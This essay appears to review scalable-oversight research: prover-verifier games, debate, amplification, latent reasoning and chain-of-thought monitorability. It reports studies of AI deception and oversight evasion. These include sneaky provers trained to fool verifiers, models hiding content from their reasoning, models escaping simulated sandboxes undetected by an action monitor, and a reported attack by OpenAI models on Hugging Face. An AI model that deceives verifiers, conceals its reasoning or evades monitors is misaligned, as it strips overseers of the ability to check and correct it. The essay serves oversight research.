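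The repeated rounds are there because a verifier that does well on ordinary solutions may do badly on solutions designed to fool it. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) argues theoretically that a verifier that learns from examples can judge new reasoning of the same kind, but may fail once someone edits proofs in response to its feedback. For the same reason, tests that only instruct a model to deceive are fairly mild. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports one such test, in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions to the smaller Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, and 9.1% when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. Neither model had trained against the other, so these figures may understate what a prover could achieve with such training.

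The errors in the sneaky solutions also changed. Early in the first round after the initial one, a high-scoring wrong answer to a question about unsold lemonade discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. Late in the third such round, another calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It set the problem up correctly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it called for four gallons instead of three, and every later step followed from that mistake. Some late errors were less subtle, such as one from the same stage that gave November 11 days.

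### What the human readers could judge

The main human study used 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgments. The researchers excluded four contractors for doing no better than chance. The contractors had no calculator or scratch paper, and the researchers told them to be lenient about language, concentrate on the mathematics, and guess if time ran out. They judged solutions from the original model, from the model trained only for correctness, and from the helpful prover after each round.

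Human readers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over its rounds of training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. This is the best evidence that training against a small verifier can keep text readable for people, and it is encouraging because no human reader took part in the training.

But the wrong solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Soundness concerns solutions written to deceive, and the contractors judged those only in an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. In the pilot, ten contractors had a minute per solution and worked through the rounds in order over about a month. A change in accuracy between rounds could therefore come from practice or fatigue rather than from the solutions.

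Three findings depend on the pilot. The first, which the paper's abstract lists among its results, is that people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds. The second is the human evidence on training with a verifier as large as the prover. The third concerns a simpler method in which the prover is not assigned a role and earns reward only for convincing the verifier. That method made verifiers somewhat harder to fool, but the pilot found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. If that is right, a verifier can become more robust without the text becoming clearer to people. Better evidence on this would be valuable because the approach uses the verifier as a stand-in for a human reader.

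### How weak the verifier should be

Training went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. For example, one sample solution to a question about the age of a girl's father concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

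A verifier the same size as the prover also gave poor results. The prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They can't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases. A verifier the same size as the prover may also need less explanation, since it can solve many of the problems alone.

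If there is a suitable range for the verifier's compute, it is relative to the prover's. As provers become more capable, a verifier with a thousandth of their compute becomes more capable too, and at some point it may follow arguments that people can't. Developers would then have to keep the verifier close to human ability, which would widen the gap between it and the prover. The results at a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute suggest that too wide a gap can make the training fail.

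### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. This difference is called the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as the correctness-only model, and Kim and Lee give final accuracies of about 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model. A developer who cares about performance would consider that a large loss, particularly on school mathematics.

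Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write clearly. The model had to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it, so training it to explain clearly also restricted how it could reason. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the first model's reasoning, which they worry could teach the model to hide its intentions.

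Kim and Lee divide the work this way between a solver, which stays fixed, and a translator, which is trained. In its faithful role the translator must keep the solver's final answer, and in its sneaky role it is given the true answer and must argue for a different one. Their version of completeness requires the verifier to accept the translation only when its answer is correct, so a solver that sometimes fails can still be checked. They prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and both conditions hold.

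Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat served as solver and translator, and Alibaba's smaller Qwen2-1.5B served as verifier. On a test set of 1,024 grade-school problems, the original Llama model got 9.6% right and the trained solver got 57.0%. Translating the solver's answers lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, to 56.9%. A prover trained by the ordinary method reached only 22.3%.

That last figure is a poor measure of the original method. Kim and Lee changed the reward, the training algorithm and the verifier's loss, gave the sneaky prover the true answer, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Their prover also wrote its proof without reasoning first, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of the low score. As in Kirchner's run, the helpful prover's accuracy fell after a certain amount of training within a round.

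The translator's answers matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, but the translator had been given the solver's answer and instructed to end with it. The score therefore shows mainly that the translator could copy a number. Kim and Lee judged legibility only by looking at samples.

One of these samples shows how little the agreement score measures. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, then adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation works out the 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round also works out the 126, but gives that as the answer. A reader has to do the missing addition to know which answer is right. Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as getting straight to the point,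 but it omits the step that justifies its answer.

In the theoretical game, the faithful translator has to argue for the solver's answer as convincingly as it can, even when that answer is wrong. The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice instead turns an above-average score from the verifier into a penalty in these cases. Using this reward requires knowing which of the solver's answers are wrong.

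### Human writing and known answers

All this work begins with models that learned from human writing. Kirchner and colleagues repeated their training with a model that had no special tuning on mathematics and got similar results, so the human-written derivations were not essential. But that model had still learned to write from human text. The helpful prover ended up about as readable as the original model, so the training preserved a style the model already had. The experiment doesn't show that a small verifier could teach a model to write for people from scratch. The verifier had also learned from human text, which is probably part of why its preferences carried over to human readers.

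The experiments also depend on knowing which answers are right, both in mathematics and in programming. Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on Python programs, half of which contained a planted bug, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as verifier. In each round they retrained both models from scratch on all earlier exchanges, as Kirchner had done with the verifier's data. The best protocols were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The researchers knew which programs were faulty, and they had no human readers.

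Training does not always need an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, for problems that often have no final answer to check. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as sound, nearly sound or fundamentally flawed. A verifier model learned to predict these scores and list each proof's errors, and a prover model then learned to write proofs that the verifier would score highly.

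At first, when grading a flawed proof, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the errors. Shao and colleagues added another model to check whether the errors were real, and its average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96. In the last two iterations, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, as graded by mathematicians.

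This reward depends on the whole argument, so a correct answer reached by luck receives little reward. The mathematicians could evidently follow the proofs well enough to mark them. But the verifier was no weaker than the prover, and in later iterations the prover started as a copy of the verifier. Nobody measured how long the proofs took to check or whether a less expert reader could have checked them. The method also still needed experts at the start, in a field where experts largely agree on what a good proof is.

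### If the solver's output were not text

The game would still be possible if a solver's final answer were readable but its working consisted of activations. Anil and colleagues ran it without any language, on a task where the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a certain colour. The verifier could examine only part of the image, and the prover could send it a list of numbers. The prover learned to send the location of the plus sign. When there was none of the right colour, it sent the location of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier learned to reject it.

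The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. Every image that the verifier accepted still contained the right plus sign. When they adjusted the numbers directly to fool the verifier, 99% of the accepted images still contained it. For a verifier that had trained with a purely cooperative prover, the figure was 0% in both tests, so the adversarial part of the training is valuable whether or not the prover uses words.

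Hammond and Adam-Day also trained players that did not use text. The problem was to determine whether two small networks of points and lines have the same structure. The verifier could pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier became nearly perfect when it could ask these questions, but not when it could only receive a message, because the test depends on asking a question.

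In both tasks, a person can easily interpret the messages because a location or a matching point has an obvious meaning. The reward did not depend on whether people could interpret them. Anil and colleagues list natural language as one of several possible channels, and suggest that verifiers built to resemble human perception could lead to proofs that people can interpret. Without such a constraint, a prover and verifier with no experience of human language could converge on any code that worked.

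Kim and Lee's translator separates writing from solving, but it only had to tidy working that their solver had already written in English. Their reward compares only the final answers, so a translator could ignore the working and construct its own proof. For school problems that would be acceptable, because a sound proof is useful wherever it came from. It would even work with a solver that had no language, as long as the translator received the problem and the answer in a form it could use.

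This stops working when the solver can do something that the translator can't. If the answer rests on an idea that no language model would find, the translator has to get it from the solver's activations, which current tools read imperfectly. Otherwise, the translator could write only a weak argument for a correct answer, and a sound verifier should reject it. Kirchner and colleagues also limit their method to subjects where people can justify conclusions in natural language, which leaves out skills such as recognising a particular face.

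## Could future AI systems lack a language channel?

A future system could move away from human language in three ways, which affect the oversight protocols very differently:

- The system reasons in activations but still writes its answers in words. The judge keeps every message, but developers lose a way to check where the messages came from.
- Several systems exchange vectors (lists of numbers) with one another and use words only with people. The judge can't read what passes between the systems.
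- The system learns from games, simulation or its own experience and never acquires a human language. The judge has no language channel at all and needs a substitute.

Almost all the evidence from 2026 concerns latent reasoning in models that write fluent English. Models have communicated through vectors in small experiments, but nobody appears to have built a general-purpose system without language. The informal word "neuralese" covers both unreadable reasoning and unreadable messages, so the two are easily confused.

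### Reasoning without written steps

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The input passes through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, from which the model picks the next token. The model then adds that token to the input and repeats the process. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares a model's written reasoning to notes on a scratchpad. One pass through the layers allows only limited computation, so the model writes down an intermediate result and uses it in the next pass. If the model could do more computation without writing anything down, it would need fewer notes.

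Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes two research models that can reason without putting each step into words. Shibo Hao and colleagues built one of them, Coconut, at Meta in 2024 from GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model. Coconut skips turning the hidden state into a token and feeds it straight back in as input. On one logic test, Coconut matched the 98.8% score of a version of GPT-2 that reasoned in words, using about a tenth as many tokens. On another, Coconut scored 97% and the version that used words scored 77.5%. But Coconut did worse on elementary mathematics, scoring 34% compared with 43%.

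A team led by Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland built a model that reuses layers instead. It has two opening layers, a block of four that it can repeat, and two closing layers. One pass through the block is equivalent to eight layers in total, and 25 passes are equivalent to 104. The model stops repeating the block when the numbers the block produces stop changing much. It scored about 28% on elementary mathematics, while a conventional model with twice as many parameters scored about 4%.

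Both models still answer in words, so either design could take part in a debate. In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge never saw the debaters' private reasoning anyway. Latent reasoning might even reduce the legibility tax, since a model that reasons in activations could use its text just for the explanation.

If debaters stopped reasoning in readable language, developers would lose a check that is separate from the debate itself. Developers can now read a debater's private reasoning and look for signs that it is defending a claim it has found to be false, or holding back a better argument. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumes that debaters don't hold back during training, and reading their reasoning is one of the more direct ways to look for violations of that assumption. Without it, developers would find it harder to establish that the messages draw on the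 system's knowledge. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls for research and investment in this kind of monitoring, although it acknowledges that the method misses some misbehaviour. The paper also warns that such monitoring may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

### Opaque serial depth

In 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of hidden reasoning. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the one before, that a system can carry out without passing the result through something people can read. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since developed a more exact version that it wants companies to track and disclose.

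Redwood represents the system as a circuit of small operations, each of which turns two numbers into one. The depth is the longest path through the circuit that avoids every readable point. When an ordinary language model writes a token, that token is a readable point, so the count starts again. The depth of a whole answer is therefore the depth of a single pass, however many pages of reasoning the model writes. For a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, it is roughly

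depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in the hidden state, n is the number of tokens in the input, and the brackets mean rounding up. Logarithms appear because a circuit can add d numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish after about log₂ d rounds.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 values and an input of 131,072 tokens. Each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the depth, for a total of 8,600. Doubling the input length adds only 100. But if the model fed its hidden state back in 1,000 times before writing anything, as Coconut does on a smaller scale, the depth would be 8.6 million.

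Looping the layers, as the Maryland model does, has a milder effect. It multiplies the depth of the looped layers by the number of loops, but the depth count still restarts whenever the model writes a token and carries nothing else forward. Four loops through all 100 layers would give a depth of 34,400, regardless of the answer's length. Redwood found no openly available model with written reasoning and a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that.

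The result depends on what counts as readable. Redwood counts a model's tokens as readable only if the model first learned to imitate material that people understand, which may include code and images as well as prose. The tokens must also keep the meanings they had in that material, and developers must not turn them into a code for other kinds of data. This last rule excludes text that a model has learned to produce mainly to store activations, even if it looks like English.

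Further training doesn't change the depth, so the model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correct answers would have kept the same depth even as its solutions became unintelligible. Redwood accepts this limitation because it wants a number that a company can calculate from a design before training begins. It also concedes that the definition overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with some long chains of operations that each take very little compute.

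### OpenAI's Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, would reveal less of its reasoning. An anonymous source said that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he didn't deny that the model used recurrence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI's researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

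Hashim finds Pachocki's figure fairly reassuring. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and couldn't do much in one pass, so a model at most twice as deep presumably still has to write down much of its reasoning. But Redwood's data suggest that doubling the depth is a bigger change than it sounds. Openly available models have hardly become deeper in recent years, and Redwood estimates that doubling the depth by looping would equal years of ordinary growth. Depth also only limits how many steps a model can take in a row, and a better-trained model may do much more with the same number of steps.

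The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this more directly by giving models mathematics problems and not letting them write any working. According to a summary by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about six. These times are estimates of difficulty, and school-competition problems may be unusually easy to do without notes. Even so, the increase is much larger than the factor of two in Pachocki's statement about depth.

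OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain how this could happen. It reports that models reason better without written steps when the underlying base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. The perplexity finding supports Pachocki's statement that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. This is somewhat worrying, because developers aim for better prediction in the first stage of training. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the correlation and asks all leading developers to publish the correlation for their own models.

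The same OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. AISI tested this ability by explicitly telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use.

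OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on monitorability, with tests under ordinary and adversarial conditions and an outside evaluation by AISI. Redwood, citing OpenAI, describes Astra's written reasoning as substantially less useful for monitoring than earlier models' reasoning. Redwood considers the cause unclear, although greater depth would fit the public evidence.

If monitors can't rely on a model's reasoning, they have to rely on its actions. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs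 in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight was likely to weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. This weakening matters because developers can't yet guarantee that these systems will behave as intended, so they need to be able to track what the systems do (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

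The hidden reasoning discussed so far occurs in models that can still explain themselves to a judge. Astra could act as a debater or prover today under the same rules as any earlier model. Many of its critics were more worried about what might come next. Several told Kahn they feared it would set a precedent, and that other companies would adopt looped layers and take them further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

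### Systems that exchange vectors

Language models that work together in pairs usually communicate in text. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative, Interlat, in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*. One model plans how to complete a household task in a simulated environment, and another carries out the plan in at most 20 steps. The planner sends the hidden state from which it picked each word of the plan, instead of the words themselves, and a small extra network adjusts these vectors for the receiver.

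The receiver has to learn what the vectors mean. Its training has three parts:

- It learns to produce the right actions for the task.
- It learns to respond differently to the correct vectors than to vectors from another task, so that it can't ignore them.
- It learns to stay close to what it would have done after reading the plan in words. Otherwise, it could satisfy the second part by changing its output in ways that have nothing to do with the task.

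Du and colleagues ran this with a larger and a smaller version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| Message from the planner | Larger model, familiar tasks | Larger model, new tasks | Smaller model, familiar tasks | Smaller model, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 70.5 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| Text | 64.3 | 62.4 | 54.5 | 47.3 |
| None | 62.1 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

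Vectors did best throughout, but sometimes by a small margin, such as about four of the 134 new tasks for the larger model. A plan in words hardly helped that model on these tasks, so this part of the experiment is a poor test of what language can convey. When the larger model received vectors from an unrelated task, its success rate fell to about 62%, roughly the same as with no message, which suggests that it did use the vectors' content. The evidence for the smaller model is weaker, because a variant with white noise completed 57.2% of new tasks, almost as many as with the real messages.

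In this first version, the planner picks a word for every vector it sends, so a person could read the plan alongside the vectors. Du and colleagues then trained the planner to feed its hidden state back in without choosing words, as Coconut does. The planner could then compress a message to as few as eight vectors, with no written plan alongside, and communicate up to 24 times faster with competitive results.

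According to Du and colleagues, Pham and others (2023) also tried debate in this form. Instead of picking one next word, each model sent an average of the vectors for all the candidate words, weighted by how likely it rated each one. This also conveyed the model's uncertainty to its partner, and the debates gave better results. But the models were pooling their views to improve an answer, not competing before a weaker judge. Such a judge would gain nothing from the averaged vectors without some way to interpret them.

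The damage to debate as an oversight protocol depends on who exchanges the vectors. If Alice is a team of models that confer in vectors before she writes a statement, the judge still sees all of her statements and Bob can still attack them. The team's discussion is another form of private reasoning. If Alice and Bob argue in vectors and send the judge only a summary, the judge can no longer see whether an objection went unanswered.

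Amplification is more vulnerable to losing its language channel, because much of its work happens in exchanges between the model that imitates the human and the model that answers. These exchanges stay interpretable because the first model copies how a human asks questions. If developers trained the two models together for speed, nothing in the training would keep the subquestions in words. A person might then be able to read the answer to the original question but have no way to examine the hundreds of subanswers used to produce it.

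A prover and verifier could also train well by exchanging vectors instead of text, as Anil and colleagues showed with their image task. The verifier would learn to judge the messages, but people couldn't read them and would have to trust its verdict.

Opaque serial depth isn't a good measure of this problem. A long chain of vector messages between models ordinarily raises the depth, but Redwood notes that switching the messages from words to vectors may barely change it if the models already reason in very deep loops of their own. Redwood proposes a different measure for that situation.

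### Systems that never learn a human language

AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. It takes a board position as input and outputs a choice of move and an estimate of who will win. It cannot explain a move in words, although the moves themselves can serve as a kind of argument.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future agents will learn mainly from their own interactions with the world and much less from human data. They also doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for reasoning. Other research programmes train "world models", which learn, often from video, to predict how a scene or simulated environment will change.

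Neither approach rules out language. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that a user asks to improve their fitness, and that learns from measurements such as heart rate and sleep. The agent has to understand the user's request, even if it learns little else from language. A system that learns first from video or simulation could also learn language later. A strong system would lack a language channel only if its developers neither trained it on language nor connected it to a model that was.

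Current research mostly starts with systems that already have a command of human language. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on reasoning, memory, communication and physical action in activations. It covers only "language-based models", including robot control systems built around a language model. These systems may use words less and less in their internal processing, but evidence from their latent reasoning is a poor guide to a system that never learned human language.

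### Will developers move away from text?

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post, collects arguments for and against AI systems moving away from written reasoning. One argument for the move is that a token carries little information. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens contains about 17 bits, roughly as much as one of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. A model that can pass on the whole hidden state can do everything that a model with written reasoning can, and may use whichever method is more efficient. Some people also seem to think productively without words. Albert Einstein, for example, reported that words played no apparent role in his thinking.

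However, much of the lost information may be useless. Writing a word forces the model to discard all but one meaning, which may help it correct errors. The human comparison is also weak evidence, since most people rely on words and find it helpful to write their thoughts down.

Developers have a better reason to keep text, which is that it makes training easier. A transformer learns from all the tokens in a passage at once. If each token's computation depends on the final hidden state of the one before, the model has to process them in order, which is much slower. The post argues that designs that avoid this slowdown had not worked at large scale. Developers also have a huge supply of human reasoning written in words, and no comparable supply in activations. Hao told Quanta that leading companies were unlikely to adopt latent reasoning soon, because they would have to re-engineer so much.

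These arguments apply more strongly to Coconut than to looped layers. A looped model can repeat its layers for all the tokens in a passage at once, so it keeps most of the benefit of parallel training. It still takes longer to process each batch of data, so a six-month training run gets through fewer batches. If the report about Astra is correct, OpenAI found a limited amount of looping worth the extra training time, but it has not shown that much deeper hidden reasoning would be worth it too.

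Visible reasoning also helps the companies and their customers find out why a model has misunderstood an instruction, and it can reveal misuse. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that investigators relied heavily on visible reasoning to reconstruct how several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. But the post's writer doubts that developers would keep readable reasoning for long if models without it were much more capable.

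When the post appeared, a prediction market gave a 47% chance that the first AI systems to transform society would primarily use text, and the writer was slightly more optimistic. The market's definition allows up to 100,000 "heavy" operations in a row, such as multiplying two matrices, before the information must pass through a form people can understand. One pass through a large open model from 2025 takes about 470, so a system could do far more hidden reasoning than that model and still count as using text. The forecast also concerns how systems reason, so even a confident prediction of neuralese would not imply that they will stop writing to people.

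The strongest reason to expect a language channel to survive is commercial. Customers want essays, emails and code, so a model whose concepts were far from human ones would have to translate them into human terms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a model that fills in forms, researches questions online and drafts summaries. A system has to understand language to do that work, whatever form its internal computation takes, so a general-purpose assistant without language is very unlikely. Customer demand is a much weaker reason to expect assistants to keep using language with one another, because customers rarely need to read those messages.

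The argument is also weaker for specialised systems. A system that designs computer chips could take a written specification and return a layout. Its owners could measure how well the chip performs and might never need the system to explain why one layout is better than another. Taking instructions and reporting results requires far less language than defending an answer against a capable opponent, so such a system could satisfy its customers and still be unable to take part in a debate.

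## Can a judge decide on evidence that is not in words?

A chip-design system that can't defend a layout in words could still show a judge a measurement or a piece of the layout. Since 2018, researchers have run debate, amplification and prover–verifier games using pixels, strings of symbols and patients' medical data as the messages. The theory behind debate also doesn't depend on language.

### The theorem behind debate

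Irving and colleagues show that a perfectly played debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. These include working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on its length, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of the system stays fairly short.

The proof takes two lines. Complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem in the form

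∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where q is the question and H is the judge's test. Alice chooses the values after each ∃ and Bob those after each ∀, so the player who is right can always win.

The rewriting relies on repeated halving. A computer with limited memory may run for an enormous number of steps, but a fairly short string of zeros and ones describes its whole memory at any moment. Suppose Alice claims that a program will output "yes" after 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) steps. She states what the memory will contain halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then states what the memory will contain at the midpoint of that half, and Bob picks again. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The prime-counting debate uses the same method.

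The messages here are strings of bits, and nothing in the setup refers to language. The messages have meaning only because the judge's test treats them as the contents of a memory or the choice of a half. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of these messages the judge has to read. Alice writes out the result of each elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one he thinks is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that operation, and its two inputs. For a computation of m operations, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which is about 43 bits for a trillion operations.

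Complexity theorists studied such games long before language models could write. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026), a paper in that tradition, cites 1995 work on "debate systems" by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor.

The theorem assumes that the players are perfect and that everyone knows exactly which problem they are solving. The halving method can also fail when a simulation involves chance. Alice could choose the random events herself so that every step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely, and Bob would have no false step to point to. In theory, the players could prevent this by fixing the random events in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

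### Go as a debate

If AlphaZero proposes a move as the best one in a Go position, only a player of about the same strength can judge it. But if a second copy of AlphaZero answers with a countermove and the two copies play until the game ends, a novice can count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) treats each move as an argument that the player's strategy is the better one. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as debate with the rules of Go in place of the human judge, and its success makes them confident that debate can reach superhuman performance.

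This is good evidence that self-play can produce strong players, but weak evidence about judging. The rules of Go define winning, so a player can't win by giving the scorer a false impression of the board. A human judge only estimates which debater is right, and a debater can exploit errors in that estimate.

Go also illustrates a risk of rewarding only the final result. A player who is behind may start a large fight, which lowers the expected score but improves the chance of winning. Irving and colleagues expect a losing debater to take similar risks. The debater might usefully search for a subtle argument that could turn out to be important, or it might make a misleading statement.

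### Debating with pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two agents see the whole image, and the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. The researchers assign one agent to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The agents take turns revealing one pixel each, up to four or six in total, and may reveal only pixels that contain ink. An agent can mislead the judge by its choice of pixels, but it can't lie about what a pixel looks like.

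In Irving and colleagues' illustration, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit a 6. The honest agent responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink.

The researchers trained a small neural network as the judge, teaching it to recognise digits from four or six random pixels, and then kept it fixed. Training it together with the agents would have required the right answers during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them. The agents needed no training, because each chose its pixels by searching through 10,000 possible continuations for every move and checking how the judge would respond.

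In the main version, the liar has to commit to a false digit before anyone reveals a pixel, and the judge compares only the two claims. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. In the other version, the liar doesn't commit to a digit, and wins if the judge's favourite among all ten digits is wrong. The percentages of images on which the right digit won were:

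| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No debate, random pixels | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| Debate without commitment, honest agent first | 51.0 | 67.4 |
| Debate without commitment, liar first | 68.4 | 81.5 |
| Debate without commitment, average | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| Debate with commitment, honest agent first | 83.8 | 87.4 |
| Debate with commitment, liar first | 86.7 | 90.4 |
| Debate with commitment, average | 85.2 | 88.9 |

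The search is slightly random, and the liar benefits from luck because it needs only one of nine lies to succeed. The researchers therefore averaged three runs of each lie. The averaging makes little difference. Without it, the results with commitment were 83.8% for four pixels and 87.7% for six.

Commitment helps so much because it reduces what the honest agent has to prove. If the liar can settle on any wrong digit, the honest agent has to rule out all nine with two or three pixels. If the image shows a 5 and the liar has committed to a 6, the honest agent only needs pixels that fit a 5 but not a 6.

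The most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, especially that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of letting the agents show only pixels with ink. The best evidence that a 5 isn't an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest agent had no way to show one.

The experiment is good evidence that an honest player can have a large advantage when nobody can fake the evidence. But the agents could consult the judge as often as they liked, so the experiment tests almost ideal play and doesn't show whether agents would learn to play this well. The judge was also a classifier with much less information than the agents, whereas debate is meant for a human judge with less ability than the agents.

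### What true facts can't show quickly

Kovařík and Carey study a general version of this game, which they call feature debate. The agents reveal true facts to a judge who knows how likely each possible state of the world is, but will consider only 2N facts, N from each agent. The judge treats the facts as if nobody had selected them, much as the MNIST judge had learned from random pixels. The debate reaches the truth if the answer depends on at most N facts, because an honest agent can reveal all of them without help, but the result can be completely wrong if the answer depends on even one more.

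Suppose a hundred switches are all off, and the judge has to decide whether they are. The honest agent has to reveal every switch to prove it, while the liar only has to avoid helping. Other questions are difficult for both sides. If the judge has to decide whether an odd number of switches are on, they may learn nothing useful until the last switch is revealed. A liar can also waste the judge's time by revealing a fact that looks damaging, forcing the honest agent to use a turn revealing another fact that makes it harmless.

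A debater that could make general claims would do much better. It could claim that all the switches are off and challenge its opponent to reveal one that is on. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims, together with rules that hold debaters to what they have said, are probably critical to debate's success. A formal statement about all hundred switches would work as well as a claim in a human language, if the judge had a rule for checking a counterexample against it.

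They also suggest a practical test for feature debate, which is to check whether going second gives an agent a large advantage. If it does, the result is probably far from the truth. The MNIST results fit this pattern. When the liar didn't have to commit, going second gained the honest agent 17 percentage points with four pixels and 14 with six. The gain fell to about 3 points in both cases when the liar had to commit.

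### Subquestions made of symbols

The five toy problems on which Christiano and colleagues tested amplification involved no natural language either. The facts, questions and answers were short sequences of symbols. In one problem, the facts assign −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six bits, and a question such as 0\*\*1\*\* asks for the total of the values of all strings that fit the pattern, where each star can be 0 or 1. The algorithm that stands in for the human replaces the first star with a 0 and queries the model for the new pattern's total. It then does the same with a 1 and adds the two answers. When no stars are left, it looks up the value.

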